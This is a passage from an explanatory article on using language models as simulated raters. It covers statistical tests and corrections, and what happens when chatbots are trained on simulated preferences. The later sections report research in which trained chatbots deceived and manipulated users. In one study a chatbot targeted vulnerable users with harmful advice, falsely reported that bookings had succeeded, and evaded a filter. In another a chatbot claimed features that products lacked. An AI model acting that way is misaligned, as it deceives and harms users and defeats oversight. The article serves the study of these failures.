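The next step allows for the model's lower cost by subtracting a fixed amount from Ana's 80%. Calderon and colleagues suggest 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 20 for experts, whose time costs the most. If Ana is an expert, the model has to beat 60%, and its 75% is significantly higher by a standard test (p ≈ 0.01). If she is a crowdworker, it has to beat 70%, and the 5-point margin could be chance (p ≈ 0.23).

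The researcher then repeats the comparison with Ben set aside, and again with Cara, and applies a statistical correction because more comparisons give more chances of a lucky result. The model's winning rate is the share of people it beats. It passes if that rate is at least 50%, so with three people it has to beat two. The standard for beating someone is lenient, since the model can beat Ana even though she did better on more pairs.

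Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and small versions of Llama and Mistral. The Llama and Mistral models could not process images, so they were tested on only eight of the datasets. The table shows the results for prompts without worked examples.

| Dataset | What people judged | Raters | Models that passed |
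|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Which of two chatbot conversations is better | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| LGBTeen | Emotional support from chatbots for queer young people | 4 experts | 2 of 6 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 3 experts | 0 of 6 |
| 10k Prompts | Quality of prompts | 13 skilled annotators | 2 of 6 |
| Framing | How articles frame climate change | 4 skilled annotators | 5 of 6 |
| CEBaB-A | Sentiment in restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 5 of 6 |
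| CEBaB-S | Star ratings of restaurant reviews | 10 crowdworkers | 6 of 6 |
| WAX | How two words are related | 8 crowdworkers | 2 of 6 |
| Lesion | Features of skin lesions in images | 6 skilled annotators | 2 of 4 |
| KiloGram | Descriptions of abstract shapes | 50 crowdworkers | 1 of 4 |

Adding four worked examples to the prompt let two models pass on SummEval, which left MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed with any prompt. MT-Bench, which uses questions from Zheng and colleagues' 2023 study, is also the dataset closest to a simulated rater's task. GPT-4o beat none of the three experts in the test, even with an allowance of 20 points. Agreement rates alone would have made it seem as good as a person, since it matched the experts' majority on 68% of items and two experts agreed with each other on 66%. The test result doesn't prove that GPT-4o was worse than an expert, because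 only about two experts judged each item, and Calderon and colleagues note that a model is less likely to pass when the human labels are inconsistent.

An overall result can hide large differences between criteria. In the emotional support dataset, every model passed on sensitivity, but all of them failed on the same four of the other nine qualities. Those four often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. On SummEval, the small Mistral model had the best average score on the test, although its ratings correlated only 0.12 with people's. Experts gave the top mark for factual consistency 89% of the time. Mistral gave it to nearly everything, while the other models gave it only about 30% of the time. A researcher should therefore test each criterion separately and check whether a model that always gave the most common answer would also pass. Calderon and colleagues offer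 a version of the test that gives more weight to rare answers.

Whether a model passes depends heavily on the cost allowance. When Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of the models, almost all of them passed on every dataset with an allowance above 30 points, and almost all failed with one below 5. Data can't determine how much accuracy a developer should give up to save money, so the developer should choose the allowance before seeing the results. A developer could also cheat by comparing the model with careless raters, so Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting how well the human raters agree with each other and using a smaller allowance when they agree poorly.

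A model gets the best possible score on this test by always picking the majority's choice, so a model that passes could still be wrong about the share of people who prefer each reply.

### When every item has different raters

Calderon and colleagues' test requires knowing who gave each label, and each person should label at least 30 items. But preference data often come from many people who make a few choices each and may be anonymous. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) introduced a version that needs at least three human labels per item, regardless of who gave them. Chatbot Arena's votes would still not qualify, because most pairs there have only one vote.

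AltRA-Test compares groups of labels instead of individual people:

1. Draw a random sample of the items, in which an item can appear more than once, and draw three human labels for each.
2. Measure how well the labels agree, using Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label, and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if the loss of agreement stays within a set margin in at least 95% of the repetitions.

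The margin is 10% of human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha. If alpha among human raters is 0.40, the margin is 0.06, so agreement may fall to 0.34. If alpha is 0.80, agreement may fall only to 0.78. The margin is therefore wider for questions of taste, where people disagree more, than for questions of fact.

To check AltRA-Test's accuracy, Omar and colleagues simulated raters and models with known error rates on items with known correct answers. With 200 items, models that were more accurate than the simulated people passed 98% of the time, and less accurate ones passed less than 5% of the time. With 100 items, the more accurate models passed 88% of the time. At the same rate of wrongly passing worse models, AltRA-Test passed more of the better models than the older test did. Its results hardly changed when each simulated person labelled one item instead of all of them.

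These simulations assume that each item has one correct answer, which is doubtful for the job-offer replies. Omar and colleagues also simulated two groups of people with different correct answers. A model usually passed if it followed the larger group, but rarely passed if it followed a smaller group that was far outnumbered.

On real data, Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset pairs (35%). This rose to 95 (47%) when each model used the best of up to five prompting methods, although some of those passes are due to luck because the best method was chosen after seeing the results. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every model passed on star ratings for restaurant reviews, and none passed on ratings of how persuasive arguments were. On MultiPref's chatbot replies, the human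 alpha was 0.28. Replacing a human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while using one from GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

Passing the test means less when human agreement is low. If people's labels are close to random, replacing one with another random label does no harm. In the simulations, a model that answered at random sometimes passed when human alpha was below 0.1, but never when it was above. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. MultiPref met this threshold, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs did not.

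A model can also pass with the whole group of raters but fail with part of it. DICES-350 contains ratings of chatbot safety by 123 people, whom Omar and colleagues divided into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed with everyone's ratings together, but only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx raters. They failed narrowly, and a model that takes 13 tests has 13 chances to fail, so this is weak evidence of a real difference. Still, a developer who cares about a particular group should test the model on that group.

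Both tests replace one person while the others stay, so a pass doesn't show that a model could replace everyone. Neither test checks whether the model's mistakes favour one chatbot, so a model could pass and still slightly favour one chatbot's style, a bias that would add up over thousands of pairs.

### Correcting the model with a human sample

A developer can instead keep the model's choices and use a smaller set of human choices to correct the total, a method called prediction-powered inference. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes the method and lists many recent uses of it to compare AI systems.

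Suppose a simulated rater prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y in 62% of 1,000 pairs. On another 200 pairs, judged by both people and the model, the model prefers X in 61% and people prefer X in 54%. The model favours X by 7 percentage points more than people do, so the developer subtracts 7 points from its result on the large set:

corrected share = 62% + (54% − 61%) = 55%

The correction works even if the model is badly biased, as long as the bias is about the same in both sets. But the corrected figure is less certain than it looks. Its standard error, which measures how far it would typically be from the true value by chance, depends on how often the model and people disagree:

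standard error = √(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + (d − 0.07²) / 200)

Here d is the share of the 200 pairs on which they disagree. The first term under the square root is the uncertainty from the 1,000 pairs, and the second is the uncertainty in the correction. The table compares the result with two simpler options. The range is the 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors on either side.

| Method | X's share | Standard error | Range |
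|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, 1,000 pairs | 62% | 1.5 points | 59% to 65% |
| People alone, 200 pairs | 54% | 3.5 points | 47% to 61% |
| Corrected, disagreement on 25% of pairs | 55% | 3.8 points | 48% to 62% |
| Corrected, disagreement on 10% of pairs | 55% | 2.7 points | 50% to 60% |

The model's choices alone seem to show that X is clearly better, but their narrow range doesn't account for the model's bias. With 25% disagreement, the corrected result is slightly less certain than the result from the 200 human choices alone. Even with a million pairs in the large set, the standard error would only fall to 3.5 points, the same as for the human choices alone. In this example, the model helps only when its choices differ from people's on fewer than about 21% of pairs.

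Many simulated raters fall short of that. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that a language model's labels matched people's on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. A disagreement rate of nearly 32% would raise the standard error in the example to about 4.2 points.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the model less weight when its choices are less informative. For the example, the calculation becomes:

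corrected share = 54% + w × (62% − 61%)

Setting w = 1 gives the simple correction, and setting w = 0 leaves out the model's choices. When disagreement is 25%, the best weight is about 0.4, and the corrected share is 54.4%, with a standard error of about 3.1 points. The model then makes 200 human choices as informative as roughly 250, so a weak simulated rater can help, but it saves the developer only about 50 human judgements. With 10% disagreement and a weight of about 0.7, the same 200 choices become as informative as more than 400.

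*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the total by a different route. It uses the human sample to estimate the model's sensitivity and specificity, which here are how often the model chooses X when people do, and how often it chooses Y when people do. With 25% disagreement, people and the model both chose X on 90 of the 200 pairs and both chose Y on 60. People chose X on 108 pairs in all and Y on 92, so sensitivity is 90/108, or 0.83, and specificity is 60/92, or 0.65. The corrected share is:

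(0.62 + 0.65 − 1) / (0.83 + 0.65 − 1) ≈ 0.56

The denominator of this fraction is about 0.49, so dividing by it roughly doubles any chance variation in the model's 62%. For a model that guesses at random, the denominator is close to zero and the correction becomes unreliable.

The human sample has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) tests corrections on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other chatbots, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and treating only 10% of the human votes as known. Each pair of chatbots has 414 to 494 votes, so 41 to 49 are known. If the chatbots are closely matched, a win rate estimated from those votes alone has a standard error of at least 7 percentage points.

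The sample also has to be representative of the pairs the model judges alone. If people judge short conversations and the model judges long ones, its bias may differ between the two. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), estimates can be biased or unstable when a judge's accuracy varies across the test set. Most versions of prediction-powered inference assume that earlier votes don't affect which pairs people see next. A developer who sends people only the pairs on which the model's choice appears uncertain would need a method designed for that kind of selection.

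### When the available raters are not the right people

A random sample of people is harder to arrange than a random sample of pairs. Crowdworkers may be younger than a chatbot's users, and some stop before they finish or skip upsetting conversations. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) adapts the correction to handle both problems. The method combines human ratings from the available people with persona ratings from a model to estimate the average rating that the target population would give.

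The method has two parts. One is a statistical model that learns to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the content and the persona rating. The other is a set of weights that makes underrepresented raters count for more:

weight = (how common this kind of rater is among users ÷ how common among recruits) ÷ chance of finishing

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are over 50, but only 50 of 200 recruits are. All the younger recruits finish, but only half of the older ones do. Each older rater gets a weight of (0.50 / 0.25) / 0.5 = 4, and each younger one gets (0.50 / 0.75) / 1 = 0.67. With these weights, the 25 older people who finished count for as much as the 150 younger ones.

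Suppose younger people rate a reply 70 out of 100 on average and older people rate it 50. The correct average for users is 60, but the unweighted average of the 175 ratings is 67. The prediction model gives 68 for younger people and 58 for older people, which averages 63 for users. Its predictions are 2 points too low for the younger group and 8 too high for the older group. Weighted by each group's share of users, they are 3 points too high on average, and subtracting 3 from 63 gives 60.

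Guerdan and colleagues call the estimator "doubly robust" because it works if either the predictions or the weights are right. If the predictions had been exactly right, there would have been no errors to weight, so wrong weights would have done no harm. With correct weights, as in the example, the errors in the predictions cancel out. Poor persona ratings don't make the method invalid, but good ones improve the predictions. Both the predictions and the weights can be somewhat wrong if the product of their errors is small enough, but the estimate will be badly wrong if both of them are.

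Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on fully artificial data and on two datasets based on real conversations. They made the raters and conversations in the human sample differ from those in the target population, and removed some ratings to simulate raters dropping out. In the table, "coverage" is how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average, so it should be about 95%.

| Method | PRISM error (scale of 1 to 100) | PRISM coverage | DICES error (scale of 1 to 4) | DICES coverage |
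|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona ratings alone | 10.0 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Available human ratings alone | 1.3 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| PPI++ | 1.0 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| RePPI, a newer version | 0.6 | 66% | 0.04 | 40% |
| Doubly robust | 0.5 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The doubly robust method had the smallest errors and by far the most reliable intervals, though they were still too narrow on DICES. Some other methods also had small errors. An error of 1 point out of 100 may not matter to a developer whose chatbots differ by 10 points, even if the interval is wrong.

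The PRISM test used real conversations, but its "human" ratings came from GPT-5, and the researchers created the persona ratings by adding errors to them. A language model also selected which ratings to mark as missing. The test shows that the statistics can recover a known average from a distorted sample, but it doesn't show that personas rate replies as people do. The DICES ratings came from real people, although the persona ratings behind the table were again altered copies of the human ones. In a separate check with real persona ratings, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini. With these ratings, the doubly robust method still had much better coverage than RePPI.

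The method assumes that recruits and users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same content alike. This may be false for the job-offer replies. Someone who has just lost a job may want more sympathy than a crowdworker of the same age, gender and education, and the weights can't correct for a difference that nobody recorded. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, dropping out must also be unrelated to the rating they would have given. Finally, every kind of user must have some chance of appearing among the raters, because if nobody over 70 took part, there are no ratings from that group to give extra weight to.

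### Screening judges without human labels

When expert raters are scarce, a developer may want to rule out bad LLM judges before asking for the experts' time. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, describe a way to do this for an AI coach that gives feedback to dental hygiene students. They check each judge for missing or impossible scores, compare smaller judges that run on local hardware with commercial ones, and test for bias towards a judge's own model family. They then check whether the choice of coach depends on the judge.

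Three local judges and two commercial ones scored two candidate coaches on seven measures. On six of the measures, two of the local judges agreed with the commercial judges about as well as the commercial judges agreed with each other. The checks also showed that some of one coach's answers had been cut off, and that one commercial judge reported finding made-up facts that no other judge found.

DeShong and colleagues don't treat this screening as validation, since judges can share a bias and agree on the wrong answer. They have not yet done the final stage, which is to compare the judges with human experts. Screening can't justify replacing experts, though it can save them from scoring the output of a faulty judge.

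### What each method assumes, and when to repeat it

| Method | Human data needed | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative Annotator Test | At least three people who label many of the same items, usually 50 to 100 each | These people are the right standard, and their labels are reasonably consistent |
| AltRA-Test | At least three labels on each of about 100 items | The labels come from the right population, and alpha is at least 0.2 |
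| Correction with a human sample | Human choices on a random sample of pairs | The model's bias is the same in the sample as in the rest |
| Doubly robust estimator | Human ratings, with details of each rater and of who dropped out | The recorded details account for differences between recruits and users, and every kind of user could have taken part |

A result from any of these methods applies to one model with one prompt. On SummEval, GPT-4o mini's average winning rate in Calderon and colleagues' test rose from 0 to 77% when they added four examples to the prompt. Changing the role from "most people" to "a career adviser" could have an equally large effect, and the developer would need new labels from career advisers because their choices would now count as correct. The developer also needs new labels when the chatbot reaches users in another country or moves from general chat to emotional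 support. A new version of the judge model needs a new test, even if the company sells it under the same name.

The correction needs new human choices even more often, because a judge's bias can depend on which chatbots it compares. In the worked example, the model overrates X against Y by 7 points. If the developer replaces Y with a new chatbot, the model might overrate X by only 2 points, or underrate it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* therefore advises against using the same human sample to correct results for different systems without good reason to think the judge treats them alike. A developer who sends a random share of every new batch of pairs to people can update the correction and notice when the model's bias changes.

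## What happens when a chatbot is trained on simulated choices?

A developer comparing two finished chatbots can subtract a known bias in the simulated rater from the result. The same bias does more harm in training, because the rater's choices change the chatbot.

### How a small bias becomes a habit

In each round of training, the chatbot writes two or more replies to each prompt, the simulated rater picks one, and software adjusts the chatbot so that replies like the chosen one become more likely. Some methods learn from the choices directly, while others first use them to train a reward model, which then scores new replies. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical overview, explains that developers often build a reward model by replacing the last layer of a language model with one that outputs a single number. They then fit the model with the Bradley-Terry formula,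 so that chosen replies get higher scores than rejected ones.

The software looks for a version of the chatbot whose replies score well, but it also penalises the chatbot for moving too far from its original behaviour. For each reply, it tries to maximise:

reward − β × ln(new probability of the reply / original probability)

A small β allows large changes. If two kinds of reply differ in reward by d, the best trade-off is:

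new odds = original odds × e^(d/β)

Suppose 10% of a chatbot's replies flatter the user, and the rater picks a flattering reply over an equally good plain one 55% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives a d of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.2. Training raises the share of flattering replies from 10% to about 45% with β at 0.1, and to 86% with β at 0.05. In a comparison between a flattering chatbot and an equally good plain one, the same bias would raise the flattering chatbot's win rate only from 50% to 55%.

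*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this effect for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. It proposes constraining training so that the new chatbot is as close as possible to the one ordinary training would produce, but no more sycophantic than the original.

### AlpacaFarm and the value of a noisy rater

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of the whole process. They wanted a cheap way to find out which training methods would work with real human choices. They took a small LLaMA model that could already follow instructions and had both crowdworkers and simulated raters choose between its replies to 10,000 instructions.

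Five of the 13 simulated raters ran on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. Their prompts differed in format, in the number of worked examples and in how many pairs the model judged at once. One GPT-4 rater was instructed to prefer long replies, and another to prefer short ones. During training, the software flipped 25% of the choices at random, which weakened the raters' preferences without reversing them. A rater that would have chosen reply A with probability p then chose it with probability 0.25 + 0.5p, so 80% became 65%.

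Without the flips, the pool agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, and a fourth person did so 66% of the time. A single GPT-4 prompt did about as well, but it was much more consistent than people. When Dubois and colleagues compared one verdict with the majority of three others from the same source, the verdict differed 35% of the time for people, 43% for the pool with flips and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

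This difference mattered in training. When the chatbot was trained on human choices, people liked it more as its reward rose up to a point, then less. This decline, called over-optimisation, happens because the chatbot starts to exploit errors in the reward model. The noisy pool reproduced the decline, but the single GPT-4 rater did not, so a researcher relying on the single rater would have trained the chatbot for too long. The single rater also made a simple method, generating 1,024 replies and keeping the one with the highest reward, look much better than reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning did better with human choices.

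Dubois and colleagues suspect that inconsistent choices produce a less accurate reward model, which gives the chatbot more errors to exploit. In their tests, random flips alone seemed enough to cause the decline, though it was strongest with both the flips and the 13 raters. With the noisy pool, the simulation ranked 11 systems in nearly the same order as people did (rank correlation 0.98). The correlation was 0.94 for the systems the researchers had trained themselves.

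However, the most realistic rater was not the best one to train on. The table shows how often people preferred each chatbot's replies to Davinci003's.

| Source of the choices used in reinforcement learning | Win rate, judged by people |
|---|---|
| People | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| No training on choices | 44% |
| Noisy pool of 13 raters | 43% |

Developers need a simulated rater that is as inconsistent as people if they want to know when training on human choices will start to go wrong. A consistent rater is better for improving a chatbot with simulated choices.

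Both the crowdworkers and the simulated raters were biased toward longer replies, and training on either group's choices made the chatbot's replies longer. Keeping the best of 16 replies raised the average length from 278 characters to 570. When someone asked for the five most common causes of stress, the original chatbot listed them in one sentence, while the trained one explained each. People preferred the small trained model to ChatGPT, probably because the researchers had told ChatGPT to keep its replies under 1,000 characters. On a similar benchmark without that limit, ChatGPT beat Davinci003 89% of the time, compared with 44% for the trained model.

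All of these models are now old, and the instructions were simple requests with no further conversation. The raters were also much more capable than the chatbot, which can't be the case when a company trains its strongest model.

### Raters learned from data

Flipping a quarter of all choices adds as much noise to easy pairs as to close ones. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a more natural kind of noise. Their simulated rater is a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scores both replies, turns the difference into a probability of picking reply A, and chooses at random with that probability. At 95% it nearly always picks A, and at 52% the choice is close to a coin toss. This rater has no role prompt and gets its preferences from the human choices it was trained on, so a developer can't switch it from "most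 people" to "a career adviser" by rewriting a sentence.

The Google DeepMind researchers used this rater to compare ways of training a Gemma model with nine billion parameters. The usual method collects all the choices first and then trains the chatbot. Their method updates the chatbot after every 64 prompts and has the rater choose between replies where its choice would be most informative. It performed as well with fewer than 20,000 choices as the usual method did with 200,000. They predict that their method with a million choices would match the usual method with a billion.

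The same Gemini-based simulated rater also scored the finished chatbots on 1,000 new prompts. Because its preferences are treated as the truth, this test can detect over-optimisation of the smaller reward model that the chatbot learned from, but not differences between the rater and people. The tenfold saving has therefore been shown only for learning this rater's preferences. People would have to compare the chatbots to confirm that it also holds for human preferences.

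Other researchers train a model to act as the user throughout a conversation. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) rewarded a simulator for writing messages that pass as a particular user's, and tested the results with 360 people. Writing like a user is a different skill from rating replies like one, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, October 2026) tried to teach a model both. Before each message, its simulator writes a private assessment of the chatbot's last reply, including the user's thoughts and a rating from 1 to 5.

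The simulators were Gemma 3 models trained on about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. The users had left no ratings, and their messages revealed little about how satisfied they were. About 14% of the follow-up messages criticised the chatbot, 1% praised it and the rest did neither. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore guessed the users' private assessments, and the simulators learned from these guesses along with the users' real messages.

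Naous and colleagues then tested the simulators' ratings on the 909 conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected, in which people rated the assistant themselves. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of ratings.

| Size of the Gemma 3 model | Prompted to act as a user | Trained as a user simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 12 billion | 0.30 | 0.40 |
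| 27 billion | 0.34 | 0.38 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller models, but the gain for the largest could be due to chance. These correlations are for single conversations, which are much harder to predict than the group averages that Dou and colleagues reported. Still, a correlation of 0.4 is modest, and many of the simulator's ratings will be far from the user's. In a separate test with the 12-billion-parameter model, a version trained to give only ratings predicted them slightly better than the full version did, but its messages were less realistic.

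The researchers also used the 4-billion-parameter simulators to train a small Qwen chatbot. On a set of user requests, the share of requirements its replies met rose from 28.8% before training to 40.5% with the prompted simulator's ratings as the reward and 41.4% with the trained simulator's. The trained simulator's more accurate ratings therefore made little difference to the chatbot. Using the simulator's own ratings took less than half the computation of calling a separate judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the assessments used to train the simulators and also judged the chatbot's replies, so the test doesn't show whether people would prefer the new chatbot.

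### When the rater takes the user's side

The role given to a prompted rater can determine what the chatbot learns. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of training a chatbot on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A language model played the users. Its prompt asked what rating out of 10 the user would give the latest reply, and in most cases also described what the user wanted.

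In conversations with a therapy chatbot, users talked about temptations such as gambling, drugs or theft. The rating prompt described some users as wanting approval. A user with a spending problem, for example, "would like the chatbot to affirm their decision to overspend". It described others as wanting the opposite. In another setting, the chatbot had to book a flight or a table with a tool that always failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the rating prompt described the user as disliking errors. The remaining conversations were about politics or whether to try something risky.

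In each round, the software treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. It then adjusted the chatbot, an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had already received safety training, and began the next round. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and theft, agreeing with extreme political views and falsely reporting that bookings had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk users out of their trip, which also kept them from discovering the booking error.

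The most worrying result came from therapy conversations in which only 2% of the users wanted approval. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from notes about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else sensible advice. This raised the average rating most, because encouraging everyone would have lowered the ratings from the other 98%. The notes described the 2% as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, but the chatbot still targeted them when the researchers left this description out.

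Standard tests mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users wanted approval, the trained chatbot's scores for sycophancy and toxicity were about the same as before training. Adding ordinary safety data did little to prevent the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking conversations, this filtering stopped the false reports, but the chatbot still steered users away from booking, which was harder for the filter to detect.

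Williams and colleagues simulated their users and wrote the wish for approval into the prompts, so their study can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for harmful advice. It does show that training can turn an assumption in a role prompt into chatbot behaviour, even if the assumption applies to very few users. The danger is greater when the chatbot is given information about whose preferences the rater is applying. A chatbot usually has no information about the crowdworker who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what works on crowdworkers in general. If a developer gives the same user profile to the chatbot and the simulated rater, the chatbot can learn a different trick for each kind of user.

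A milder version of the problem soon appeared with feedback from real users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) cites this incident in its work on sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

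### Judging after the outcome

Users in the booking conversations gave high ratings because they didn't yet know that the booking had failed. In *RLHS* (short for "reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delayed the simulated person's verdict. The person acts on the chatbot's advice and learns something about the outcome before judging the chatbot.

Most of the tests took place in an imaginary online shop. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution and prefer the cheapest one that has it. The chatbot could see the features of three televisions, but the customer had to ask about them. Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, who visited two shops, decided what to buy in each and chose the shop with the better service. With immediate feedback, the customer chose a shop based only on the conversations. With "partial hindsight", the customer first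 found out whether the product they had bought met the requirement.

Liang and colleagues also calculated how well each purchase served the customer. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If the suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77.

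A Llama 2 chatbot trained on immediate feedback learned to please customers by claiming that products had features they lacked. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its customers' average score for the purchase was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight instead lowered satisfaction to 0.41 but raised the purchase score to 0.18.

Hindsight helps because the chatbot can change what a customer expects from a television but not what the television can do. Raising those expectations can earn a higher immediate rating even when they are false, but false expectations lower a rating given after the purchase. This only works if the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the chatbot's claims, so the model that simulates it shouldn't take its facts from the conversation.

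The researchers then tested two trained Llama 3 chatbots on 200 people, half with each chatbot. The participants made imaginary purchases and rated their chatbot from 1 to 5, before and after learning whether the product met their requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
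| Score for the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse for its customers, so a simulated rater that predicted them perfectly would have missed the difference too. In a separate check, 30 people judged each of 10 pairs of shops, and the simulated customer chose the same shop as the majority every time. Ten pairs are too few to establish near-perfect agreement, but the result suggests that poor imitation of people did not cause the problem with immediate feedback, and that real people's ratings would probably also have trained the chatbot to mislead them.

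With partial hindsight, customers learn nothing about the products they didn't buy, so they can't detect false claims about them. In one case, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended a $950 model as the only suitable option, although a $770 model also had them. The customer got adjustable racks and had no reason to complain. The researchers also tested a version in which the simulated customer learns the facts about every product and can detect such claims.

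A shop is an easy case because the outcome can be looked up in a table. With the job-offer replies, the outcome depends on how the new job turns out and what other offers would have come. A model could simulate the next six months, but it might overestimate how well people do after accepting lower pay. The chatbot's replies couldn't cause that error, but the chatbot would still learn from it to recommend accepting the job.

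### What the user would like, or what serves the user

A developer can tell a simulated rater to choose either the reply the user would like or the one that would serve the user best. With the job-offer replies, the rater might choose A for its sympathy under the first instruction and B for its plan under the second. Each instruction in effect gives different weights to qualities such as warmth and practical help, and a chatbot trained on the rater's choices learns to reply according to those weights.

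The main advantage of asking a rater what the user would like is that a developer can check the answer by asking the user. It also leaves the decision to the user. Someone who has already decided to take the job may want only reassurance, and a rater that marks down a reassuring reply because a plan would be "better for them" overrules an adult on a matter they know more about than the rater does.

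There is also evidence that people don't want endless flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions on matters such as investing and sharing money, some of them after talking to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, talking to it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, and their answers became more accurate on questions with a correct answer. People found a more sycophantic version of the chatbot less useful and less enjoyable.

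This seems to conflict with the finding by Kirk and colleagues that people favoured more flattering replies. Both results make sense if people like a moderate amount of flattery and dislike more. Training on real people's choices would then tend to stop increasing flattery near that amount, because people would start to choose the plainer replies. A simulated rater whose prompt says that the user wants approval may never start choosing them, in which case training would make the chatbot more flattering than real users will tolerate.

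The reason to ask what serves the user is that people don't know everything relevant when they give their rating. The participants in the shop experiment were about equally satisfied with both chatbots until they saw what they had bought. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimising language models for people's well-being, adds that a chatbot rewarded for affirming users may stop distinguishing between comforting someone and endorsing their beliefs. It cites reports of chatbots that kept confirming users' delusions when those users were frightened and unsure.

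"What serves the user" is harder to check, however, because there may be no human choice to compare it with. The rater has to apply its own idea of a good life, or the prompt writer's. Appeals to well-being are also easy to make. When Williams and colleagues had one of their trained chatbots write out its reasoning, the reasoning nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

Asking for the user's judgment in hindsight is a compromise, since the user remains the judge but knows more. In the role prompt for the job-offer replies, a developer could ask for "the reply this user will be most glad to have received six months from now". To check the resulting choices, the developer would have to ask real users six months later. That is slow and expensive, but the developer could limit it to the pairs where this prompt and the original one lead to different choices.
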